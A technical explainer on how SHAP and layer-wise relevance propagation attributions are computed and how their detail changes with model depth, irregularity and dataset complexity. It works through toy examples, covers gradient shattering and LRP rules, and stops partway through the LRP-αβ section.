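# How SHAP and LRP attributions change with model and dataset complexity

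## What SHAP and LRP compute, and how detail and complexity are measured

A feature attribution method takes one prediction of a trained machine-learning model and gives each input feature a number, called its attribution, that represents the feature's share of the prediction. For a model that estimates a patient's risk of death, the features might be age, blood pressure and arm circumference. For an image classifier, they are usually the pixels. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered it. All the attributions for one input, laid out in the shape of that input, form an attribution map, which for an image is a heatmap.

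*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a neural network's output score backwards, layer by layer, to the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which treats the features as players in a cooperative game and measures how the output changes as players join.

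SHAP and LRP attributions are both meant to add up to a known total, but that total doesn't determine how they are distributed. Two maps of a thousand pixels can have the same sum even if nearly all the attribution is on five pixels in one and spread thinly over all thousand in the other.

### The Shapley value

SHAP uses a formula from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on cooperative games. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain it with the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution is a weighted average of the difference in profit with and without her, taken over every possible group of colleagues. In a model, the features correspond to the employees and the output to the profit.

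Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, $S$ for a subset that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. With three features, the empty set has weight 1/3, each of the two one-feature sets has 1/6, and the set of both other features has 1/3. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when feature $i$ is added, over all orderings of the features.

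From this reading the *efficiency* property follows at once. In any single order, the changes start at $v(\varnothing)$, where nothing is known, and end at $v(N) = f(x)$, the actual prediction. They add up to the difference, and so do their averages:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing).$$

In the usual versions of SHAP, $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average prediction over the data, so the attributions sum to the prediction minus that average.

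The Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies four properties, one of which is efficiency. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the other three in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*: two features that add the same amount to every set get equal attributions; a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero; and the attributions for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each. This uniqueness is much of SHAP's appeal, but it holds only for a given $v$. Chen and colleagues stress that the properties concern the game and not the model, which matters when two people define the game differently.

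The number of subsets in the sum also doubles with each added feature. With twenty features, each attribution involves 524,288 subsets. Most SHAP software therefore estimates the values, for instance with the sampling method KernelSHAP, and this estimation adds error.

### What the model outputs when a feature is missing

Most models cannot run with missing features. A value function is the rule for filling them in, and the simplest one replaces each missing feature with its value in a fixed reference input, the *baseline*. The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with height, weight and gender as features and an all-zero baseline. For a male subject, gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. The attribution changes even though the predictions do not, because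 zero stands for a different gender.

For that reason SHAP usually averages over many replacement values instead of one. There are two main ways to draw them. The *interventional* value function draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ is a random draw of the rest. The missing features keep their correlations with one another; only their link to the known features breaks. The *conditional* value function keeps that link as well, and draws the missing features from cases that agree with what is known:

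$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Interventional and conditional SHAP coincide when the features are independent, but can differ greatly when they are not. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, interventional SHAP reduces to $\beta_i (x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, so a feature with coefficient zero gets zero attribution. Conditional SHAP can give such a feature a nonzero attribution. In a mortality model that Chen and colleagues discuss, body mass index received high conditional attributions even though the model did not use it as an input, because it correlates with arm circumference and systolic blood pressure, which the model did use.

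Researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake, as Sarpong and Commey recount. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum objected that conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that interventional values evaluate the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as a tall person's height with a toddler's weight. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) favored conditioning in *Explaining by Removing*, arguing that only it respects the axioms of probability. Chen and colleagues seem to give the most useful answer. They recommend interventional values for learning the model's functional form and conditional values for learning what information its output carries.

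Conditional values are also harder to estimate. Conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet requires other people of exactly that height, and the data may contain none. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, then assumed independent features to approximate it. Much SHAP software makes the same assumption, so two programs that both claim to compute SHAP values may compute different quantities.

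### LRP and the conservation of relevance

SHAP in its general form needs only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas LRP also uses the network's internal activations and weights. A typical network has layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the activations $a_i$ of the neurons below it by weights $w_{ik}$, adds up the products, sometimes adds a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function. The most common such function is ReLU, which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise.

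LRP gives each neuron a quantity that Bach and colleagues call relevance. The output neuron's relevance is the prediction itself, and each layer hands on the whole of what it received:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

This is the conservation principle. The relevances at the input layer are the attributions, and they sum to $f(x)$ rather than to the difference between $f(x)$ and an average. Lundberg and Lee therefore treat LRP as having an implicit baseline in which every neuron's reference activation is zero.

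Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the pixels. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* with two uninformative maps. One assigns $f(x)/d$ to every pixel regardless of the image, where $d$ is the number of pixels, and the other assigns all the relevance to the first pixel. Both maps conserve relevance and contain no negative values. Bach and colleagues had already stated that LRP is a set of constraints with many solutions, so a user still has to choose a rule for dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs.

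The basic rule divides in proportion to what each input contributed on the way up:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k .$$

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) lists it under its now usual name, LRP-0. If an input pulled against the neuron's total, its share is negative, and the shares of the others then exceed 100% to make up for it. The rule LRP-z+ avoids this by ignoring the negative connections. For activations that are zero or positive, it is

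$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}^{+}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^{+}}\, R_k , \qquad w^{+} = \max(w, 0).$$

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) derives the LRP-z+ rule and shows that another rule, LRP-γ, which favours positive weights, becomes LRP-z+ as its parameter γ approaches infinity.

LRP conserves relevance exactly only under certain conditions. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) lists LRP-ε, which adds a small constant to the denominator, among the few rules that break conservation. Biases also break it if the denominator includes them, because their share of the relevance then reaches no input. The LRP-ε formula in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) includes biases in the denominator.

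### One prediction worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to set the methods apart. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Both hidden neurons have activation 1 and the output is 2. The network has no biases and $f(0,0) = 0$, so SHAP and both LRP rules have the same total to hand out.

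LRP-0 assigns relevance 1 to each of the two hidden neurons because they contributed equally to the output. The first neuron received +2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, a total of 1, so it passes relevance 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. The second neuron received input only from $x_2$, so it passes all its relevance to $x_2$. The total relevance of $x_2$ is −1 + 1 = 0, and the attribution map is (2, 0).

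Under LRP-z+, the hidden neurons again receive a relevance of 1 each. The rule excludes the first neuron's negative connection, so that neuron passes all its relevance to $x_1$. The second passes its relevance to $x_2$, so the map is (1, 1).

*SHAP.* The four subsets have the values $v(\varnothing) = f(0,0) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = f(1,0) = 2$, $v(\{2\}) = f(0,1) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 2$. Adding $x_1$ first raises the value by 2, and adding it second raises it by 1, for an average of 1.5. For $x_2$ the increases are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The map is (1.5, 0.5).

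The same prediction therefore yields a sparse map, an even map and one in between, all correctly calculated. Around the point (1, 1) the function equals $2x_1$, because the $-x_2$ in the first neuron cancels the $+x_2$ in the second. LRP-0 keeps this cancellation, while LRP-z+ drops one of the two cancelling terms. SHAP averages over inputs where the cancellation occurs and inputs where it doesn't, such as (0, 1), where the first neuron is off.

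The choice of value function can change the attributions further. Suppose the data contain only two kinds of case, (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers. The average prediction is then 1, so the SHAP attributions sum to only 1. Interventional SHAP combines values from the two columns freely and gives (0.75, 0.25), the same proportions as before. Conditional SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5) because each feature determines the other in these data, so whichever is added first in an ordering receives the entire change.

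### Measuring concentration

Comparing how detailed two maps are requires a measure of how widely the attribution spreads across features. The common measures first drop the signs and rescale the attributions to sum to 1, which gives each feature a share $p_i = |\phi_i| / \sum_j |\phi_j|$.

The *entropy* is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits, where terms with $p_i = 0$ count as zero. It is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 d$, when all $d$ features have equal shares. Because this maximum grows with $d$, entropies should be divided by it before inputs of different sizes are compared.

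The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income, runs the other way. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest it is

$$G = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} (2i - d - 1)\, p_{(i)},$$

which is 0 for a perfectly even map and $1 - 1/d$ when one feature has everything.

The third measure is the smallest number of features whose shares together reach 80% of the absolute attribution. It is the easiest measure to explain to someone reading the map.

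For two maps of four features the three measures come out as follows.

| Shares | Entropy (bits) | Gini coefficient | Features that carry 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 4 |

The maps from the small network fall in the expected order. Entropy is 0 bits for LRP-0, 0.81 for SHAP and 1 for LRP-z+, and the corresponding Gini coefficients are 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The count is coarser, at 1 for LRP-0 and 2 for both SHAP and LRP-z+.

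Dropping the signs hides cancellation, which matters for noisy maps. Attributions of 101 and −100 sum to 1, but their shares are almost equal, so the pair scores close to a perfectly even map on all of these measures. High entropy can therefore come from many small contributions or from large ones that cancel.

### Too detailed or too sparse, compared with what

A map is too detailed when it spreads attribution over many features that matter little, and too sparse when it gives zero or almost zero attribution to features that do matter. Whether a feature matters has to be judged by something outside the map, so these numbers alone are not enough to tell whether a map is too detailed or too sparse. For example, an entropy of 2 bits over four features is exactly right if the model computes their average.

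An attribution can be judged against the model's own behaviour. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) calls this standard fidelity, though faithfulness is the more common term. Features with high attributions should be the ones whose removal hurts the network most. Under this standard, two exact tests of the model's behaviour can still disagree. In the small network, LRP-0 gave $x_2$ an attribution of zero. Removing $x_2$ from the full input leaves the output at 2, so zero looks correct. Adding $x_2$ to the empty baseline raises the output from 0 to 1, so zero looks too sparse.

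Attributions can instead be compared with the patterns in the data. A researcher who generates artificial data knows which features determine the label and can check whether the attribution map finds them. This standard differs from the first whenever a model ignores an informative feature or uses an uninformative one. In the mortality model, the attribution to body mass index is excess detail if the question is what the model computes, but correct if the question is which measurements carry information about the model's output.

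Often the reference is a human annotation, such as a box around the dog or a radiologist's outline of a tumour. The score, called localisation, is the proportion of attribution that falls inside the annotation. This reference is convenient for images, but it is the least directly tied to the model. If a classifier recognises tumours by a short stretch of their edge, a correct map covers only that stretch. Compared with the full outline, the map is too sparse, and a smooth blob that fills the whole region will score at least as well while describing the classifier less accurately.

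In their survey of theory, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers have not widely accepted any evaluation strategy as objective, and that different strategies often produce very different assessments of the same methods. A claim that maps get worse as models grow is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know what reference the maps were judged against.

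### Kinds of complexity

"Complex model" covers at least four properties, and they come apart easily.

A network's depth (its number of layers) and its parameter count can both increase without changing the function it computes. A stack of ten linear layers without biases computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a single layer does, and with a zero baseline both SHAP and LRP-0 return the same products $\beta_i x_i$ for either network. Similarly, replacing one hidden neuron with a thousand copies, each with a thousandth of the outgoing weight, adds parameters without changing the function, the SHAP values, or the results of LRP-0 and LRP-z+.

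The other two properties, interaction and irregularity, describe the function. Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. In the running example of Sarpong and Commey, $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, setting only one feature to 1 leaves the output at 0, and each feature's Shapley value is a half. Irregularity is how abruptly the output or its slope changes over short distances. A function can have one property without the other. For example, $x_1 x_2$ has an interaction but is smooth, while $\sin(50x_1) + \sin(50x_2)$ has no interaction but its slope along each axis changes sign about every 0.06 units.

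SHAP depends only on the function the model computes, though this can include the function's values on inputs that never occur in the data. LRP also depends on how the network is wired. Wherever $x_2$ lies between 0 and $2x_1$, the small network gives the same output as a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$, but LRP-z+ gives (1, 1) for the network and (2, 0) for the neuron. SHAP with a zero baseline also gives different values, (1.5, 0.5) for the network and (2, 0) for the neuron, but this is because it evaluates them at (0, 1), which is outside that region and where their outputs differ. Conditional SHAP would give identical values for both if all the data lay inside the region.

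Datasets can also be complex in several ways, each of which affects attributions at a different point. The number of features determines how many subsets the Shapley formula includes and how many inputs a map can assign credit to. Correlation among features makes the interventional and conditional SHAP values differ. When the target is nonlinear, meaning that no weighted sum of the features can predict it, an accurate model has to learn interactions or curvature. The number of classes matters because each class has its own output score, and a map explains one score at a time. The rarity of the signal affects how concentrated a good map should be, as when a lesion occupies 1% of a scan. The number of training examples does not appear in the LRP formulas and enters SHAP only through the sample of data that supplies replacement values. Otherwise, it affects attributions through the trained model.

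That last route makes it hard to run a controlled experiment. Adding a hundred irrelevant features to a dataset requires a larger first layer in the network, and the retrained model may also be less accurate and more irregular than the old one. If its maps then look noisier, the extra features, the larger layer and the poorer fit could each be the cause.

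## Why basic LRP maps become noisy in deep networks

Part of the noise in LRP maps follows from the algebra of the basic rule, LRP-0. If all the neurons are ReLUs, LRP-0 gives each input a relevance equal to its value times the gradient of the output with respect to that input, so erratic gradients make the map erratic too.

### LRP-0 as gradient × input

The gradient is the list of slopes $\partial f/\partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Before its ReLU, neuron $k$ computes the total $z_k = \sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k$, where $b_k$ is the bias. Here, the denominator of the LRP-0 rule is this whole total, including the bias.

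The equality $R_k = a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$ holds at the output, where the relevance is $f(x)$ and the slope of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. If it holds for one layer, then neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k}\, a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_i \sum_{k:\, z_k > 0} w_{ik} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

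An active neuron has $a_k = z_k$, so the two cancel. An inactive neuron has $a_k = 0$ and drops out. The last step is the chain rule. Repeating the argument down to the input gives $R_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, called gradient × input. For example, the output of the small two-neuron network equals $2x_1$ around (1, 1), so the slopes are 2 and 0. Multiplying them by the inputs gives (2, 0), the same map as LRP-0.

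Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a more general version. For any activation function $\sigma$, LRP with a negligible ε equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ replaces each neuron's slope $\sigma'(z)$. The ratio equals the slope for ReLU but can be far larger for the sigmoid, whose value at zero is 0.5. At $z = 0.01$, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 and its ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that attributions in networks with such activation functions were concentrated on a few features, and they suspected that these large ratios were the cause. LRP with a negligible ε can therefore give noisy maps with one activation function and overly sparse maps with another.

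Around any given input, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant $c$ that comes from the biases, so the biases receive $c$ and the input attributions sum to $f(x) - c$ instead of $f(x)$. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 3)$ at $x = 1$, the output is 4, of which $x$ gets 1 and the bias 3. A negative bias can make the input attribution larger than the output. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 9)$ at $x = 1$, the output is 1, but $x$ gets 10 and the bias −9. Leaving the biases out of the denominator restores conservation, but LRP-0 then no longer equals gradient × input.

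### A small zigzag with steep sides

Take $f(x) = x$ and add a zigzag that repeatedly rises from 0 to 0.01 and falls back, with slopes of 10 and −10. Each rise and each fall covers 0.001 of the $x$-axis. The combined slope is 11 on the rises and −9 on the falls. Two neighbouring points near $x = 1$ give the following:

| $x$ | Output | LRP-0 attribution of $x$ | Share of the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
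| 1.0005 | 1.0055 | 11.0055 | −10 |
| 1.0015 | 1.0065 | −9.0135 | 10.02 |

The output changes by 0.001, but the attribution changes by 20. The size of this jump doesn't depend on the zigzag's height. If the zigzag had the same slopes but a hundredth of the height, it would barely affect any measure of the model's accuracy, and the attribution would still jump by 20. SHAP with a baseline of zero gives $x$ the difference $f(x) - f(0)$, which is close to 1 at both points because it depends on the function's values and not on its slopes.

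A deep network can build functions like this with far fewer neurons than a shallow one. With one hidden layer, a network needs about one neuron for every kink, or about a thousand between 0 and 1. In a deep network, a layer with two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and each further fold doubles the number of teeth. Ten folds give 512 teeth, and scaling them to a height of 0.01 gives slopes of ±10.24. This construction doesn't show that deep networks compute such functions in practice.

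### Gradient shattering

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi et al. (2017) studied how the gradient varies from one input to the next in networks with random initial weights. Their simplest network took a single number as input and had 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient moved like a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

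Their explanation counts paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active. With random weights of mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs correlate only through paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that any two inputs share a quarter. Each extra layer then keeps half the paths for either input but only a quarter for both, which halves the correlation. After $L$ layers it is

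$$\rho_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{2^L},$$

or about 0.001 after 10 layers and 0.00000006 after 24.

A residual network adds each layer's input to its output through a skip connection, which passes the gradient back unchanged for every input. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the gradient by $1 + 1 = 2$ and the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by $1 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac32$. The correlation between these gradients still falls exponentially with depth $L$, as $(3/4)^L$, but more slowly than in a network without skip connections. It is 0.06 after 10 layers and 0.001 after 24.

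The large improvement comes from combining batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread, with a constant β that shrinks what each layer adds. The correlation then falls only as about $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. For a residual network of 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. In a plain network of that depth, it is indistinguishable from zero. They also tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Gradients became more like white noise as depth increased, and this happened much faster without skip connections.

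These results are limited evidence about trained networks, which are the ones people nearly always want to explain. The theory covers random initial weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The assumption about shared neurons also holds on average only with batch normalization. Without it, neurons in deep plain networks tend to be always on or always off, which leaves the network closer to linear. The assumption also treats all pairs of inputs alike, although two inputs close enough to activate exactly the same neurons have identical gradients.

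Another gap in the explanation is that shattering describes how gradients vary between inputs, whereas a noisy heatmap varies between neighbouring pixels of one input. Convolutional networks partly close this gap. If shifting an image by one pixel leaves the output unchanged, the gradient at one pixel equals the gradient at the next pixel of the shifted image, so gradients that vary erratically between shifted images also vary erratically within a single map. Real networks are only approximately shift-invariant, so this argument is suggestive at best.

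### What the ε term does

The constant that LRP-ε adds to the denominator takes the sign of the neuron's total:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k .$$

Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and receives contributions of 5.1 and −5, so its total is 0.1. LRP-0 passes on 51 and −50. Adding ε = 0.1 doubles the denominator, so the shares shrink to 25.5 and −25, which sum to 0.5. With the same ε, a neuron with contributions of 6 and 4 would lose about 1% of its relevance. A neuron without a bias passes on the fraction $|z|/(|z| + \varepsilon)$ of the relevance it received, so ε mainly damps neurons whose total is small, either because their contributions are small or because those contributions cancel.

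That fraction also makes the map change more smoothly as the input changes. Under LRP-0, a neuron that crosses its threshold goes immediately from no influence on the map to full influence, which causes the jumps. With ε above zero, the neuron's influence starts at zero and grows with its total. For the zigzag built with one hidden layer and one neuron per kink, the effect depends heavily on the size of ε.

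| ε | Lowest attribution near $x = 1$ | Highest attribution near $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 11 |
| 0.000001 | −9 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

However, adding ε breaks conservation. At ε = 0.1, about 17% of the output reaches neither $x$ nor the biases. Such losses compound with depth. A neuron with a total of 1 passes on 91% of the relevance it receives, so twenty layers of such neurons pass on only 15%.

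In practice ε is often too small to help. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, give 0.000001 as a typical setting and attribute the noise in deep networks to the large relevances that arise when contributions cancel. To measure the noise in each layer of four networks that segment images or detect objects, they recorded the relevance of each channel (one of the feature detectors in a convolutional layer) and calculated how much it varied between images of the same class. Averaged over layers, this variation was 0.65 to 1.12 for LRP-ε and 0.19 to 0.47 for LRP-z+.

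The variation was greatest in layers near the input, as expected if noise builds up from the output back to the input. But Dreyer and colleagues also found noisy LRP-ε attributions in higher layers, such as layer 20 of a segmentation network whose encoder ends at layer 10. That layer is only a few layers from the output, so a correlation that halves with every layer doesn't obviously explain the noise there. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences between images, since different features can matter in two pictures of a bus.

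Variable attributions were not necessarily spread across more channels. With LRP-ε, 22.5% to 37.9% of the channels accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with 21.9% to 53.0% for LRP-z+.

### Irrelevant features in the forward pass

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features as they pass through the layers. They doubted that erratic gradients were the main cause. If a patch of background produces a positive pre-activation in at least one neuron of every layer, the ReLUs let its signal through, and the gradient at that patch is generally not zero. Their experiments used gradients, and their numerical comparisons left out LRP-ε because it equals gradient × input in ReLU networks. Their results for gradient × input therefore apply to basic LRP as well.

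In one experiment, a convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 after the upper left corner of every training image was replaced with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient maps were still nonzero on the patch. In a quantitative version with the same patch in every image, gradient × input and most of the other methods attributed a non-trivial amount to the patch.

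In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, by hand or by mask. They then switched off activations at intermediate layers in random order, either on the object or on the background, and measured the correct class's lead over the next-highest class. Switching off object activations reduced this lead more, but the feature maps seemed to retain object and background to a similar degree. The researchers judged this similarity by eye and left measuring it to future work.

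The patch experiment shows that attribution can fall on features that carry no information about the label, but such a map may still be accurate about the model. A nonzero gradient on the patch means that the output would change if the patch changed. Every training image contained the same patch, so training didn't push the network to ignore changes in it.

The two explanations are also compatible. Shattered gradients would make attributions fluctuate between similar inputs, while unfiltered background would put attributions in the wrong place, whether or not they fluctuate. Averaging over slightly altered inputs should remove the fluctuations and leave any stable response to the background. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients this way, was among the methods that still gave the random patch a non-trivial amount of attribution. This fits the explanation by Kim and colleagues, although averaging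 over a limited number of samples leaves some fluctuation.

### Averaging over perturbed inputs

Averaging slopes over perturbed inputs works for the zigzag if the perturbations are large enough. Shifts much smaller than 0.001 mostly stay on the same rise or fall and give the same slope. Shifts that span many teeth give slopes of 11 and −9 about equally often, so the average approaches 1. The average converges slowly, with a typical error of $10/\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ samples, which is 1 after a hundred samples and 0.1 after ten thousand.

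In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) made the same point about real networks, that the samples have to leave the region where the network is linear. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a trained 121-layer network, DenseNet121, and scored each map by how quickly the output fell as they replaced the highest-ranked regions with noise (lower is better). With 100 samples, the score was 23.45 at a noise scale of 0.0001, 21.25 at 0.5 and 23.54 at 2, so very small and very large perturbations both scored worse than the one in between.

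The SmoothTaylor test does not fully isolate the effect of gradient shattering, because the method multiplies each gradient by the random perturbation. Where the gradient is constant, these products average to zero and leave only sampling noise, so tiny perturbations would give poor maps even in a network without shattering.

For LRP itself, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, worked out how fast averaged maps settle. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, as it does for gradients, but the constant in front depends on the range of values an attribution can take. For gradients, the bound on that range grows with the size of the weights in every layer. For LRP-β, a form of the LRP-αβ rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, the weights drop out. If the relevance at the output is 1, the range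 for a network of $n$ layers is at most

$$1 \ \text{ for } \beta = 0, \qquad 2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} \ \text{ for } \beta > 0.$$

The case β = 0 is LRP-z+. Binder and colleagues prove a similar bound for LRP-γ when γ is large enough, but these bounds do not apply to LRP-0 or LRP-ε.

The bounds are also loose. For β = 1 and ten layers, the range is 786,432. Even for β = 0, the bound requires 185 samples to guarantee with 95% probability that one pixel's average is within 0.1 of its expected value. That margin is a tenth of all the relevance in the image.

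For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Binder and colleagues made two separate sets of perturbed copies, averaged the attribution maps within each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. One of their networks, ResNet-50, uses ReLUs, so its results for gradient × input also apply to LRP-0. With added Gaussian noise, the distance for gradient × input was about 337 times that for LRP-z+, but much of this reflects the different scales of the two kinds of map. After they rescaled every averaged map to the same length, the ratio was 5.4 with 25 samples, 6.8 with 50 and 8.0 with 100. The ratio would stay constant if both methods' averages were converging at the same rate, so the rise suggests that noise still dominates the averaged gradient × input maps even after 100 samples.

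The difference was smaller in other comparisons, and in some it was reversed. For colour and brightness perturbations on ResNet-50, the ratio of gradient × input to LRP-β with β = 1 was 1.1 to 1.2. On the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny, the rescaled averages of LRP-γ were further apart than those of gradient × input in every test.

### Whether the noise is in the model

Faster convergence doesn't make an averaged map more accurate about the original input. For the zigzag, the average of 1 describes the function's trend over a neighbourhood, but the slope isn't 1 anywhere in that neighbourhood. The single map's attribution of 11 matches the slope at the original input, where raising $x$ by 0.0001 raises the output by 0.0011.

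It is a mistake to read 11 as the share of the output that $x$ accounts for. Multiplying the slope by $x$ assumes that the slope holds all the way from 0 to 1, when it holds over only a thousandth of that distance. The bias share of −10 corrects for that assumption. A bias share much larger in magnitude than the output is therefore a useful warning that the attributions extrapolate too far, and software could easily report it next to the heatmap.

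Kim and colleagues list the possibility, which they credit to Smilkov and colleagues, that noisy maps from trained networks are accurate, and that pixels that look randomly scattered may really be central to the network's decision. Experiments by Dreyer and colleagues give this idea some support. They switched off channels in order of relevance and measured how much the output changed. Despite its variability, LRP-ε scored higher than LRP-z+ in three of the four networks.

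But its advantage came mainly from the first few channels. As Dreyer and colleagues removed more of them, LRP-γ and LRP-z+ often did better, which they attributed to those rules filtering out noise. This is roughly what we would expect from the zigzag, where local slopes predict small changes well and large ones poorly. So it seems most likely that basic LRP often describes an irregular function correctly for small changes, and that the error arises when people use the map to judge the effect of removing whole regions of the image.

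## How LRP rules make maps smoother, sparser or less class-specific

Under LRP-0, positive and negative contributions that cancel each other make the maps noisy. Several other LRP rules reduce this noise by giving negative contributions less influence. Rules that ignore negative contributions altogether remove most of the noise, but they can make the maps for different classes almost identical.

### LRP-γ and LRP-αβ

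LRP-γ multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing a neuron's relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^{+})}{\sum_h a_h (w_{hk} + \gamma w_{hk}^{+})}\, R_k .$$

LRP-γ is the same as LRP-0 when γ = 0 and approaches LRP-z+ as γ grows. In the small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at (1, 1), the first hidden neuron has relevance 1 and receives +2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. With γ = 1, the +2 counts as 4, so the total is 3 and the neuron passes 4/3 to $x_1$ and −1/3 to $x_2$. The second neuron passes its relevance of 1 to $x_2$ for any γ.

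| γ | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.5, the LRP map equals the SHAP map with a zero baseline. But at the input (2, 1), the two agree only if γ = 0.75, so no single γ reproduces SHAP for every input, even for this network.

LRP-αβ divides the positive and the negative contributions separately:

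$$R_i = \sum_k \left( \alpha \frac{a_i w_{ik}^{+}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^{+}} - \beta \frac{a_i w_{ik}^{-}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^{-}} \right) R_k , \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0,$$

where $w^{-} = \min(w, 0)$. The positive contributions together receive α times the neuron's relevance, and the negative ones receive −β times it. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule is LRP-z+. The most common setting with negative relevance is α = 2 and β = 1.

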